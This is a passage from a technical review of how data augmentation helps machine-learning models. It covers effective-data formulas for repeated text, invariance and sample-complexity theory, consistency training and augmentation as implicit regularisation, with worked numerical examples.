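For text, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, estimated the value of repeating or paraphrasing a fixed collection. They trained language models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and measured data in tokens, the words and word fragments that such models process. If D is the number of fresh tokens and D′ the number of derived ones, the effective amount of data is

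effective tokens = D + η × D′

where η is the value of a derived token relative to a fresh one. It starts near 1 and falls as D′ grows, so the total approaches a ceiling. Their fitted constants imply that, at 20 fresh tokens per parameter, paraphrases can add at most about 18 times the original data for a model with 50 million parameters, but only about 0.7 times for one with 600 million.

Larger models thus gained less from derived text, whereas wider image networks gained more from augmentation. The difference may come from the baselines. Geiping and colleagues' unaugmented networks had trained on each picture dozens of times or more, and wide networks may overfit more with that much repetition, which leaves more room for augmentation to help. Qin and colleagues compared derived text with fresh text that their models had trained on only once.

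*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds that earlier formulas for effective data predict too low a loss when a model trains on the same data many times, and that the error grows with each repetition. The paper adds a separate penalty for overfitting, because repeated text can eventually do harm, which a count of extra fresh tokens cannot represent.

### Equal accuracy does not mean equal information

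An augmented model may match one trained on three times as many real pictures even if the copies contain less information than the missing photographs. Text experiments show that a high exchange rate does not require new information. Under Qin and colleagues' formula, for a model with 600 million parameters and 20 fresh tokens per parameter, a second pass over the same text is worth nearly nine tenths as much as the same amount of new text. A mirror image was worth about as much to ResNet-18, yet word-for-word repetition adds no information. The second pass helps because the model did not extract everything from the text in the first. That can't be the whole explanation for images, since the unaugmented networks had also passed over their pictures many times.

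Large gains can occur without transformed copies. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), an ensemble of language models, each trained repeatedly on the same 4 billion tokens of text, outperformed standard training on 73 billion tokens. The paper reports this as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency, which came from making better use of the existing text rather than adding more.

Copies can also help when they are worse than the originals. For *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model repeatedly on 75 million tokens. Replacing a random 15% of the input tokens with arbitrary ones lowered the best loss on new text from 4.015 to 3.841, and the best combination of augmentations lowered it to 3.805. Corrupting a sentence removes information from it, and the researchers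 attribute the improvement to regularisation.

Some evidence favours the data view. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) describes networks that predict the forces on atoms, trained for 100 passes on 1% of the available data. Without augmentation, the usual power law between loss and computation held during the early passes, then broke down as the networks overfitted. With augmentation it kept holding, as one would expect with fresh data. But a good regulariser could also prevent overfitting, so the result fits either explanation.

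The exchange rate sometimes behaves unlike a quantity of data. It can be negative, as it was for blur, and it is undefined if the augmented model is more accurate than the reference curve's limit. On MNIST, the models make so few errors that the reference curve is nearly flat. The multiple for random crops there was 1.16 with two copies of each digit, undefined with four and 1.17 with eight. These jumps are much more likely to reflect tiny changes in accuracy than changes in how much information the copies contain.

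Still, flipping adds information that the original photographs lack, namely that mirroring preserves the label. The engineer supplies this fact, and without it a program could not work out from a photograph of a cat alone that the mirrored copy should also be labelled "cat". The fact applies to every photograph in the collection and to any taken later. A new photograph of a different cat adds information that flipping cannot, such as what other cats look like.

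## The view that augmentation teaches an invariance

On the invariance view, augmentation helps by ruling out models. If mirroring never changes the correct label, we can rule out every model that gives different answers for a photograph and its mirror image, without collecting more photographs. The sample still has n examples, but there is less left to learn from them.

### From d weights to one

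Take a picture with a single row of d pixels. A cyclic shift moves every pixel one place to the right and puts the last one back at the front. A linear function multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results, so learning one means estimating d weights:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Suppose the correct output does not change under cyclic shifts. If pixel 3 has brightness 1 and all the others are black, the output is w₃. After one shift, only pixel 4 is bright and the output is w₄, so the two weights must be equal. The same holds for every pair of neighbours, so all d weights are equal. The output is then this shared weight times the picture's total brightness, and the shared weight is the only number left to estimate.

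Augmentation leads to the same result without anyone working it out. If the training set contains all d shifts of every example, shifting the whole set by one pixel only changes the order of its members. So if least squares has a single best solution on this set, the weights can't depend on position.

The dimension r of a space of functions is the number of coefficients needed to specify one function in it. The invariant functions in the space form a smaller space of dimension r_inv. For linear functions of d inputs under cyclic shifts, r is d and r_inv is 1.

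### Averaging along an orbit

In practice, training rarely uses every copy. Online augmentation uses one random copy at a time, and this still lowers the orbit-averaged loss because each step is unbiased. Suppose the slope of the loss with respect to some parameter is 0.2 on a photograph and 0.6 on its mirror image, so the slope of the orbit-averaged loss is 0.4. A step on one random copy uses either 0.2 or 0.6, and over many steps these average to 0.4.

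Averaging over each orbit also removes the variance along it, meaning the differences among copies of the same example, just as it did in the calculation of the effective sample size. Chen and colleagues apply this to the slopes from which training determines the parameters. For a model with one parameter, a large n and exact invariance, their result becomes

variance of the fitted parameter with augmentation = variance without it − (average variance of the slope along an orbit) / (n × curvature²)

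where the curvature measures how sharply the expected loss bends at its minimum. The gain is large if copies of the same example pull the parameter in different directions. If the model is already invariant, all copies pull it the same way and there is no gain. This is how the invariance view differs most clearly from the view that copies are extra data, which would lead one to expect some benefit even then.

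They also studied a small two-layer network whose correct output is unchanged by cyclic shifts of its d inputs. Using simulated inputs, they estimated that augmentation improves the precision of the fitted weights by a factor of about d/2. With d = 30, augmentation would help about as much as having 15 times as many examples.

### When the invariance is only approximate

Most photographs are only roughly as likely as their mirror images. Suppose we want to estimate how much brighter the right half of a photograph is than the left, on average. On a scale from 0 to 1, let the true average difference be 0.01 and the standard deviation between photographs be 0.2. With 100 photographs, the ordinary estimate has a standard error of 0.02. Averaging each photograph with its mirror image always gives an estimate of exactly zero, which is off by only 0.01, so flipping helps. With 10,000 photographs,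 the ordinary standard error is only 0.002, and flipping makes the typical error five times larger. The two methods have the same typical error at 400 photographs.

Chen and colleagues call this the invariance-variance trade-off. For any estimator with finite variance, they show that augmentation changes the mean squared error by

−(average variance of the estimate along an orbit) ± Δ

The term Δ is an upper bound on the harm from imperfect invariance. It depends mainly on the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of estimates from original and transformed data, which is the smallest average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other. Δ also grows with the original estimator's bias and with the largest value the estimator can take, but it is zero if the invariance is exact. A larger group of transformations usually removes more variance but may add more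 bias. For example, adding quarter-turns to flips would average over more copies of each image, but most of the new copies would be sideways.

More training examples reduce the variance but not the bias, so an imperfect symmetry is most useful when examples are scarce. Chen and colleagues find the same trade-off in a bound on the expected risk, which they derive using Rademacher complexity.

### How much a few random transformations achieve

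Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026), in *Data Augmentation*, ask how many transformations it takes to get the full benefit of a symmetry. They study projection estimators, which build a function from r fixed components, such as waves or polynomials, that are uncorrelated and have the same average size. The estimator finds each component's coefficient by multiplying each training output by the component's value at that input and averaging over the n examples.

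Their result for regression follows in a few steps:

1. Each coefficient is an average over n examples, so its variance is at most a constant divided by n. The constant depends on the noise and on the largest value of the correct function. Adding up r coefficients gives a total squared error of order r/n.
2. For these estimators, training on transformed copies gives the same function as training on the originals and then averaging the fitted function over the transformations. Averaging over the whole group removes everything in the fitted function that is not invariant.
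3. If the correct function is invariant, everything removed was noise. The r_inv invariant coefficients remain, with an error of order r_inv/n.
4. A random set S of transformations removes only part of the noise in the other coefficients. Its expected squared size falls by a factor of |S|, the number of transformations in the set.

Together these give

expected squared error ≈ r_inv/n + r/(n|S|)

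up to constant factors, and Tahmasebi and colleagues show that no better formula of this kind is possible for random sets. With r = 1,000, r_inv = 10 and n = 10,000, and with the constants ignored, the errors are:

| Transformations | Invariant part | Remaining noise | Total error | Originals needed for the same error without augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 91,000 |
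| 100 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 500,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 909,000 |
| whole group | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |

Full augmentation is as good as having 100 times as many originals. Most of the benefit comes from the first r/r_inv transformations, here 100. At that point the two parts of the error are equal, so further transformations can at most halve the error. The size of the group does not appear in the formula, so the threshold can be 100 even for an infinite group.

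The formula closely resembles the one for the variance of an average over dependent copies. If all r coefficients are equally noisy, the error is proportional to

(r/n) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/|S|), with ρ = r_inv/r

In the example, ρ is 0.01, so the effective sample size cannot exceed n/ρ, or 1,000,000. Correlated copies can increase it this much because 990 of the 1,000 true coefficients are zero, and averaging over random transformations moves their estimates towards zero.

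The proof assumes an exactly invariant target, a group that leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, and one random set of transformations shared by all examples. The formula gives the expected error for a single task. A set that can be reused safely for every function in the space must be larger by a factor of about the logarithm of r or of the group's size, whichever is smaller. If the group is large, this raises the threshold in the example from 100 to about 700. In general, the fitted function is exactly invariant only if the whole group is used, but the error stops improving with far fewer transformations.

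The result also applies to two-class classification, where the prediction is +1 or −1 according to the sign of the fitted function. The error rate then exceeds that of the best possible classifier by at most about the square root of the error above. In the example, 100 transformations lower this limit from 32% to 4.5%. But a neural network has no fixed list of components, so the formula does not give the number of copies to make when training one.

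### When the gain equals the size of the group

A common rule of thumb is that a symmetry group with |G| members makes each example worth |G| examples. This is right for linear functions under the d cyclic shifts, since r/r_inv is d, but it can be far too high for other groups. Five inputs can be reordered in 120 ways, but a linear function of them has only five weights, so its r/r_inv cannot exceed 5.

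The ratio rises for more complicated functions. The table counts the independent polynomials in five variables whose terms all have the same degree, and those among them that stay the same under every reordering:

| Degree | All polynomials | Invariant polynomials | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 | 2 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 1,001 | 30 | 33 |
| 20 | 10,626 | 192 | 55 |

Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, count a closely related family of polynomials and prove that the invariant share approaches 1/|G| as the degree rises. They apply this result to kernel ridge regression, which predicts a new example's output from a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples, as measured by a function called the kernel. With few examples, the method can recover only simple functions, for which the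 symmetry helps less. As the number of examples n grows, it can use polynomials of higher degree, and the gain approaches a factor of |G|. For a large group in many dimensions, getting close to that factor may take an enormous n.

These results compare an ordinary kernel with an invariant one, which averages the similarity over all transformations of one of the two inputs. They also apply to augmentation, because an ordinary kernel trained on all |G| copies of every example gives exactly the same predictions as the invariant kernel trained on the originals. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021) cite a proof of this in *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models*. The copies of one example have the same label and are interchangeable in the augmented set, so they receive equal weights. Adding up their weighted similarities to a new input is then the same as using the averaged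 kernel.

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, extend the theory to many more kinds of input space and to infinite groups. With an invariant kernel, the squared error shrinks in proportion to

(V/n)^(s/(s + p/2))

where s measures how smooth the correct function is, p is the dimension of the space of orbits and V is its volume. They also show that no other method can improve on this rate. A finite group leaves p unchanged and divides V by |G|, provided that every member other than "do nothing" moves some input. This has the same effect as multiplying n by |G|.

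An infinite group can also reduce p. For example, suppose the task is to learn the average temperature at each point on a globe, with s = 2. If temperature depends only on latitude, it doesn't change under rotations about the axis, and each orbit is a circle of latitude. The surface has two dimensions, but the space of orbits has only one, running from pole to pole. The exponent therefore rises from 2/3 to 4/5, so collecting 1,000 times as many measurements divides the error by about 250 instead of 100. This gain keeps growing with n, so no fixed multiple of n can describe it.

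Mei and colleagues reach a different answer because they let the number of inputs, d, grow along with n. To learn an invariant polynomial of degree ℓ, an ordinary kernel needs more than about d^ℓ examples and an invariant kernel more than about d^(ℓ−α), where α depends on the group. For cyclic shifts of a row of pixels, α is 1, so the invariant kernel reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of d. For square images that can shift only horizontally, α is 1/2 and the factor is √d. In both cases, the factor equals the number of possible shifts.

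The rule of thumb fails for smooth signals made of d waves. Such a signal can shift by any fraction of its length, which makes the group infinite, but the gain is still only d. Shifting a smooth signal by a tiny amount produces almost the same signal, so most of the copies are redundant. Bietti and colleagues point out that groups whose size grows exponentially with d may also give much smaller gains in this setting, even though the gain for a fixed d would eventually approach |G|.

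In a simulation with d = 30, Mei and colleagues tested shift-invariant polynomials of degree 1, 2 and 3. The ordinary kernel needed on the order of d, d² and d³ training examples before its error fell, whereas the invariant kernel needed a constant number for degree 1, on the order of d for degree 2 and d² for degree 3. The invariant kernel also needed far fewer examples to reach the same error rate on MNIST digits that had been given random cyclic shifts. On the digits, the gain grew as they kept more of each image's wave components, then levelled off because the finest components vary little between images.

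Geiping and colleagues measured a multiple of 1.88 for horizontal flips with a neural network. This roughly fits the invariance view, but it doesn't distinguish that view from counting each mirror image as a new photograph, because both predict about 2. The invariance view's prediction rests on an assumption about complexity. Flipping a picture twice restores it, so any function of the picture is the sum of a part that flipping leaves unchanged and a part whose sign it reverses. If these two parts are about equally complex, r/r_inv is about 2.

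### Averaging predictions after training

An ordinary model can be made invariant after training by averaging its predictions over the transformed copies of each new input. For projection estimators, this is equivalent to augmentation. For kernel ridge regression with many inputs, Mei and colleagues show that it barely helps, which suggests that invariance is not all that matters.

The two methods make different kinds of error. A projection estimator estimates every coefficient with some noise, and averaging removes the noise from the coefficients that should be zero. An ordinary kernel with too few examples to fit polynomials of degree 3 leaves them out of its predictions almost entirely. The part it fits is already close to invariant, so averaging hardly changes it and cannot restore the missing polynomials. Training on the copies can recover the invariant ones, because there are far fewer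 of them and the same n examples may be enough to fit them. The invariance is therefore most useful during training, when it affects which functions the model can learn.

### Augmentation can be better than plain training without being optimal

In *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022) measure the gain for classification by the number of examples needed. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the learner must reach an error rate of at most ε with high probability. If some rule in the class makes no errors, the number of examples needed is roughly a measure of the class's richness divided by ε.

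The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of labels. Suppose that 100 pictures can each appear at 36 angles, and that a flexible class can label all 3,600 versions in any way, so its VC dimension on them is 3,600. With augmentation, training needs only one version of each picture to learn the labels of the other 35. The relevant measure is then the VC dimension across orbits, which counts at most one input from each orbit and is 100 here. Shao and colleagues prove that the number of examples set by this smaller dimension is enough for augmentation whenever some rule in the class fits all the originals and their copies. They also construct cases in which any method without information about the group needs the much larger number set by the ordinary VC dimension.

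Augmentation uses the invariance only for training examples, while a better method can also use it for the input it has to classify. For example, suppose the possible inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and their negatives, and the transformation changes the sign. Every rule the learner can choose assigns label 1 to exactly 50 of the positive numbers and label 0 to everything else. The real inputs are the 50 positive numbers that the correct rule labels 0.

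After 20 of these, augmentation has given the learner those 20 numbers and their negatives, all with label 0. The learner must still choose a rule from the class, so it has to give label 1 to 50 of the 80 positive numbers it hasn't seen. If it chooses at random, it will mislabel about 19 of the 30 remaining real inputs. A learner that also uses the copies of the new input makes no mistakes, even without training examples. For example, every rule gives −7 the label 0, so an invariant answer for 7 must also be 0.

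Shao and colleagues prove that the minimum number of examples needed depends on a still smaller measure, the VC dimension of orbits, which counts only labellings that are constant on each orbit. It is zero in the example with whole numbers. That example is artificial, but it shows that a learner can fit all the copies without using everything the symmetry implies.

Augmentation can do worse than plain training if no rule in the class fits both the originals and the copies. Shao and colleagues describe photographs of land birds on land and water birds on water, with a class of two rules that use only the background. One labelled photograph is enough to tell which rule is right. Once each photograph also has a copy with the other background, each rule gets exactly half of the augmented set right, so their error counts are the same. A learner could still choose correctly if it could distinguish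 originals from copies, but mixing them discards that information.

### Keeping copies of the same example together

Ordinary augmented training also ignores which copies came from the same original. To the loss function, two versions of one cat photograph are simply two pictures labelled "cat", like photographs of two different cats. Consistency training uses the missing information by penalising a model for giving different outputs on copies of one example:

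loss on the originals + λ × total difference between the outputs on each original and on its copies

The setting λ controls the strength of the penalty. *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) compares this method with training on pooled copies, which treats every copy as another labelled example.

Their theory starts with linear regression on d inputs, where each label contains noise of variance σ². The augmentation changes the inputs in d_aug independent directions that have no effect on the correct output. If the penalty is strong enough to force exact agreement, the expected squared errors are

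consistency training: (d − d_aug) × σ²/n

pooled copies: (d − d_aug + d′) × σ²/n

where d′ lies between 0 and d_aug and depends on the transformation. The error here is the average over the training inputs and their copies.

A single irrelevant input shows where d′ comes from. Because of the noise, least squares on the originals gives this input some weight w instead of zero. If each original gets one copy with the input doubled, consistency training requires the same output for both values, so the weight must be zero. Least squares on the pooled data reduces it only to 0.6w, because the original and its copy carry the same noisy label and the fit still partly follows that noise. If the copy reverses the input's sign instead, the two versions pull the weight in opposite directions, so pooling also gives zero. If the inputs are uncorrelated, doubling an input adds 0.9 to d′ in the formula,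 and reversing its sign adds nothing.

Yang and colleagues simulated a problem of this kind with 50 examples, σ² = 1 and 30 inputs, only five of which affected the output. If the augmentation changes the other 25, the error with consistency training is 5/50, or 0.1. If it doubles ten of them and reverses the sign of the other 15, d′ is about 9 and the error with pooled copies is about 0.28. The measured errors matched the theory for a range of such combinations.

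They then compared the methods on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. They trained a WideResNet, a convolutional network with relatively wide layers, on 10,000 labelled pictures with seven randomly transformed copies of each. The accuracies are averages over five runs:

| Training method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Originals only (λ = 0) | 62.82% |
| Pooled copies | 69.40% |
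| Consistency, λ = 1 | 68.63% |
| Consistency, λ = 5 | 70.56% |
| Consistency, λ = 10 | 70.52% |
| Consistency, λ = 20 | 68.65% |

The best consistency result is 1.2 percentage points above pooling, a small gain compared with the 6.6 points that pooling itself adds, and consistency training has the advantage of an extra setting to tune. The comparison with λ = 0 is more informative because consistency training never uses the copies as labelled examples. It only penalises differences between the network's outputs for the copies and for their originals. That penalty alone raised accuracy by 7.7 points. This is good evidence that the benefit of augmentation can come from agreement between copies rather than from a larger labelled set. It doesn't settle why agreement helps, because the penalty could also work by making the network smoother.

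Keeping copies together mattered most when there were few of them. With λ fixed at 10, the accuracies were:

| Copies per picture | Pooled copies | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.92% | 70.06% |
| 3 | 69.04% | 70.77% |
| 7 | 69.25% | 70.74% |
| 15 | 69.30% | 70.31% |

One copy with the penalty was better than 15 pooled copies. This fits the idea that a model learns the invariance directly from a pair of copies known to belong together, but only indirectly, through shared labels, from a pooled set.

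The penalty doesn't involve labels, so it also works on unlabelled pictures. FixMatch, an established method for learning from both labelled and unlabelled pictures, already uses it this way. When Yang and colleagues added a consistency penalty on the labelled pictures as well, accuracy rose from 67.74% to 71.24% with 5,000 unlabelled pictures, and from 70.76% to 74.04% with 20,000.

The penalty can also enforce a false invariance. When each copy was made with two random transformations in succession, consistency training reached 70.65% accuracy and pooling 69.32%. With ten, consistency training fell to 68.95%, below pooling at 69.66%. Yang and colleagues think that so many changes sometimes alter what a picture shows, so the penalty pushes the model to give equal outputs for pictures whose correct labels differ. They kept the penalty's weight, λ, at 10 in this test, and a weaker penalty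 might have done less harm.

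## The view that augmentation is a form of regularisation

Consistency training adds a penalty to the loss deliberately. On the regularisation view, ordinary augmentation adds a penalty too, although nobody writes it into the training objective. A regularised objective has the form

training objective = average loss on the n examples + λ × penalty

where the penalty depends on the model and λ sets its strength. To fit chance features of its training labels, a model usually needs large weights or an output that changes sharply between similar inputs. A penalty on either makes such a fit more costly. This typically reduces variance, meaning how much the fitted model differs from one training set to another. It often increases bias, the error that would remain after averaging the models fitted to many training sets.

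### Input noise and ridge regression

The simplest case is an augmentation that adds random noise to the inputs. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, analysed it for neural networks, but for a linear model with squared loss the derivation is short and exact. Let the model be f(x) = w·x, the weighted sum of the inputs, and let ξ be noise with mean zero and variance σ², drawn independently for each input. The loss on one noisy copy is

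(w·(x + ξ) − y)² = (w·x − y)² + 2(w·x − y)(w·ξ) + (w·ξ)²

Now average over the noise. The middle term disappears because the noise has mean zero. In the last term, the products of noise from different inputs average to zero, which leaves σ² times the sum of the squared weights:

average loss over noisy copies = (w·x − y)² + σ²‖w‖²

This is ridge regression with a penalty of strength σ². The equation holds for any amount of noise and any number of original examples if training averages over all possible noise, which online augmentation does in the long run. A fixed set of k copies gives only an approximation.

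Training on an unlimited supply of noisy copies therefore has the same effect as adding one term to the loss, and that term can be calculated without making any copies. The copies add only the assumption that small changes to the input should not change the output much.

Suppose there is one feature with mean zero and variance 1, and the added noise has variance σ² = 0.25. If least squares on the original examples gives the weight b, training on noisy copies minimises (b − w)² + 0.25w², apart from a constant. The solution is w = b/1.25 = 0.8b, so the noise shrinks the weight by 20%.

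Whether this helps depends on how reliable b is. If the correct weight is 1 and b has variance v across training sets, the expected squared error of the weight is v without noise and 0.64v + 0.04 with it, because shrinking multiplies the variance by 0.8² but makes the average estimate 0.2 too low. Noise helps if v is greater than 1/9. If the labels contain random error with variance 4, v is about 4/n, so noise helps with fewer than 36 examples and does harm with more. If the feature's correct weight is zero, noise always helps.

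### From noise to shifts and rotations

For a curved function, the equivalence is only approximate. With one input and small noise, a Taylor expansion gives f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + ξf′(x) + ½ξ²f″(x), where f′ is the slope and f″ the curvature. Inserting this into the squared loss and averaging over the noise gives

average loss ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ²f′(x)² + σ²(f(x) − y)f″(x)

The term with f′ penalises steep slopes. The last term multiplies the model's error on the example by the model's curvature there. It can be negative without limit, so minimising it directly would be unsafe, and Bishop drops it. (His printed formula gives it an extra factor of ½, which doesn't affect the argument.) With a flexible model and plenty of data, the best f(x) is close to the average label at x. The errors at x then nearly cancel, even if individual errors are large, and the dropped term becomes negligible for small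 noise. For a linear model, f″ is zero, so the dropped term is also zero.

The argument is weaker when data are scarce, which is when augmentation usually matters most. A small training set rarely contains several labels for nearly the same input, so the errors are unlikely to cancel. The term is still small if the network fits every label almost exactly, but it may not be if the fit is poor.

Bishop also derives the penalty for the cross-entropy loss, which is common in classification. It equals q(1 − q) times the squared slope of the score from which the network computes q, the predicted probability of a class. The factor q(1 − q) is 0.25 for a prediction of 50% but only about 0.01 for one of 99%, so noise smooths the score mostly where q is close to 0.5.

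Shifts and rotations change many pixels together. As the angle α grows, a rotated picture follows a curved path through the space of all possible pixel values:

rotated picture = x + αT + ½α²B + smaller terms

T is the tangent vector, the direction in which the path leaves the original. To calculate it, one rotates the picture by a tiny angle, subtracts the original pixel by pixel and divides by the angle. B describes how the path bends. If the angles have mean zero and a small variance τ², the same expansion gives

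average loss ≈ (f(x) − y)² + τ² × (slope of f along T)² + τ² × (f(x) − y) × (curvature of f along the path)

In *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning*, Leen (1995) derives this link between transformed copies and a penalty. For very small transformations, the penalty's strength is the variance of the distortions. The approximation again drops the term containing the model's error. Here that term does not vanish even for a linear model, because the path an input follows as it is transformed is curved.

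In *Tangent Prop*, Simard, Victorri and colleagues had already proposed adding the slope penalty directly instead of making copies. They objected that distorted copies are "highly correlated" with the originals and so add little information for the computation they require. In a small test, a network with one input had to learn a function with three flat sections. It needed about 8,000 passes through its data when trained on several points from each section, but about 1,300 when trained on one point per section with a penalty on the slope there. Each pass also took less computation with the penalty, so training was roughly ten times faster overall.

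The direct penalty can also be made as strong as one likes, whereas copies regularise more strongly only with larger distortions, which may change the correct label. However, Simard, Le Cun and colleagues (1998) warn in *Transformation invariance in pattern recognition* that a network with too little capacity will not benefit from the added constraint.

A slope penalty controls the model only close to each original training example. A function can be flat at a photograph yet change abruptly when the photograph is rotated by ten degrees. The theory does not cover mirror flips, because a flip cannot be made very small.

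### How augmentation reshapes the spectrum

For a linear model with squared loss, large transformations need no Taylor expansion. Let m(x) be the average of all the copies of x, and C(x) their covariance matrix, which records how the inputs vary together across copies of that one example. If the label stays the same, then

average loss over copies = (w·m(x) − y)² + wᵀC(x)w

The last term is the variance of the model's output across the copies. Hazy Research's *Automating the Art of Data Augmentation* (2020) describes a similar, approximate result for kernel classifiers, in which augmentation averages the copies' features and penalises their variance.

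In a simple example with flips, regularising and learning an invariance are the same calculation. A model might describe a photograph by the brightness of its left half, a, and its right half, b, with weights w₁ and w₂. If half the copies are mirror images, the penalty is (w₁ − w₂)²(a − b)²/4. The average copy has the same brightness on both sides, so the fit to the labels depends only on w₁ + w₂. Training can therefore remove the penalty by making the weights equal, which makes the model invariant to flips without fitting the labels any worse.

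In *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022) use this formula to compare how augmentations affect the data's spectrum. The spectrum is the list of variances along the data's uncorrelated directions (the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix). They show that augmentation acts approximately like ridge regression on data rescaled to shrink the directions in which the copies vary a lot relative to the others.

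If the features are uncorrelated, the augmentation leaves their averages unchanged and there are plenty of examples, each weight shrinks by the factor

feature's variance / (feature's variance + variance added by the augmentation)

Gaussian noise adds the same variance to every feature. Random masking instead sets each feature to zero with some probability and scales up those that remain, so that the average stays the same. Masking with probability 0.2 adds a quarter of each feature's own variance. The factors are then:

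| Variance of the feature | Noise with σ² = 0.25 | Masking with probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

Adding noise nearly eliminates the low-variance feature, whereas masking treats all three features as if they had the same variance. Lin and colleagues call this effect of masking "isotropizing" the data.

Masking helps most when it targets irrelevant features. In one simulation, Lin and colleagues used 128 features of equal variance, only one of which affected the output. They masked the other 127 with probability 0.2 and varied the probability for the relevant one. Masking the relevant feature less than the others reduced the bias and left the variance roughly unchanged. Their theory also shows that if the relevant features are masked more than the rest, the bound on the bias is no better than for a model that always predicts zero.

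Uniform masking can do serious harm when there are more features than examples. Many sets of weights then fit the training data exactly, and the penalty determines which one training selects. For a single example with feature values 2 and 1 and the label 5, very weak noise selects the weights 2 and 1, so the larger feature contributes 4 to the output and the smaller one contributes 1. Very weak masking selects 1.25 and 2.5, so each contributes 2.5. This difference remains however weak the augmentation is, unless it is zero.

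In many data sets, a few directions have most of the variance and also carry most of the signal. A preference for those directions is then useful, and masking removes it. In Lin and colleagues' bound, ignoring constant factors, the squared bias as a share of the signal's variance is

(ψn + p)² / (n² + (ψn + p)²)

where p is the number of features and ψ is the masking probability divided by one minus that probability. With 1,000 examples and a masking probability of 0.2, the share is about 11% for 100 features and 99% for 10,000.

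Shrinking the weights does less harm in classification than in regression. Multiplying all the weights by 0.8 makes every numerical prediction too small but doesn't change its sign, so the predicted classes stay the same. In Lin and colleagues' classification experiments, masking improved performance at every rate they tried.

They also used the theory to design an augmentation that rotates the list of input values, rather than the picture, by a fixed angle in randomly chosen planes. Its penalty is lighter in directions where the data vary a lot, so it preserves the structure that masking removes. For models with many more features than examples, they show that its bias is about as low as that of ordinary least squares and its variance is of the same order as that of ridge regression. In simulations it performed about as well as carefully tuned noise and depended less on the chosen strength.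 The variance in these results comes from label errors, with the inputs held fixed, so the results are compatible with Huang and colleagues' examples in which augmentation made the risk more variable.

### Predicting the test error from dependent copies

Lin and colleagues' bounds show how the error behaves but do not give its exact size. In May 2026, Morisset, Durmus and Hardy derived a formula for the error in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation*. It applies to random-feature regression, which trains only a network's last layer, with weights θ, on the p features produced by its frozen inner layers. The formula is accurate when n is large, including when p grows in proportion to n.

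The training objective combines the loss on the originals with the loss on the copies:

(1 − α) × loss on originals + α × average loss on copies + λ‖θ‖²

Morisset and colleagues handle the dependence between an original and its copies by pairing the features of each original with the average features of its copies. The members of a pair can depend on each other in any way, but different pairs are independent, so random matrix theory still applies. The resulting formula depends only on the averages and covariances of the features and labels in the real data and under the augmentation.

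The penalty matrix Λ measures how much the features vary, and vary together, across copies of the same example, averaged over examples. Augmentation adds αθᵀΛθ to the ridge penalty λ‖θ‖². The added term penalises most heavily the directions in which the copies differ most, whereas the ridge penalty treats all directions equally. In a simplified case where the frozen features suit the task and augmentation leaves their averages unchanged, augmentation improves on plain ridge regression if the copies differ mainly in directions that carry little signal. If they differ mainly in directions that matter for prediction, the extra bias can outweigh the reduction in variance.

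Morisset and colleagues first tested the formula on synthetic data with 1,000 input variables, whose variances fell steadily from first to last. One random network generated the labels, and another with a different structure supplied the 700 features for the regression, so the model could not represent the correct function exactly. The augmentation replaced randomly chosen input variables with noise. For ridge strengths between 0.01 and 1, the predicted errors closely matched the measured ones, and augmentation reduced the error throughout this range, mostly by lowering the model's variance. The bias barely changed until the augmentation became unrealistically strong, probably because the mismatch between the two networks already caused much more bias than the augmentation added.

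They then removed the central 5 × 5 pixels from MNIST digits and used the remaining 759 pixels to fill them in, a task known as inpainting. They tried added noise, random masking that kept 85% of the pixels, and a combination that replaced the masked pixels with noise. All three reduced the test error when training images were scarce, again mostly by reducing variance, with only a limited increase in bias. The predictions were almost indistinguishable from the measurements when the features were raw pixels, but were less accurate near the peak of the error curve when a network supplied the features.

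The MNIST comparison fixed the ridge strength at 0.001, which is very weak, so it does not show that augmentation is better than a well-chosen ridge penalty. With raw pixels, adding noise of variance 0.0625 at α = 0.75 is exactly equivalent to raising the ridge strength to about 0.048, so better tuning would have achieved the same gain without any copies. The synthetic result is stronger evidence, because augmentation helped at every ridge strength in the tested range, including the best one.

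The formula is more useful for explaining an augmentation's results than for choosing an augmentation. To use it, a practitioner would have to estimate properties of the whole data source, and Morisset and colleagues leave a practical test for future work. The formula also omits any effect of augmentation on the inner layers, which in most networks learn their features during training.

### Gradient noise and flat minima

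The penalties described so far come from averaging the loss over copies. Augmentation may also regularise through the randomness of the training steps. In the earlier example of a photograph and its mirror image, a step on one random copy uses a slope of 0.2 or 0.6, while a step on both always uses their average of 0.4. The averaged loss is the same in both cases, but the steps on one random copy are noisier.

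Many researchers associate noisy training with flat minima, which are parameter settings where small changes to the parameters hardly raise the loss. They also associate flat minima with better accuracy on new data. Geiping and colleagues tested part of this reasoning by training ResNet-18 on transformed copies of pictures. They used either fresh random copies or a fixed set of four per picture. They also either spread the copies of a picture across different batches or put several in the same batch and averaged their effects.

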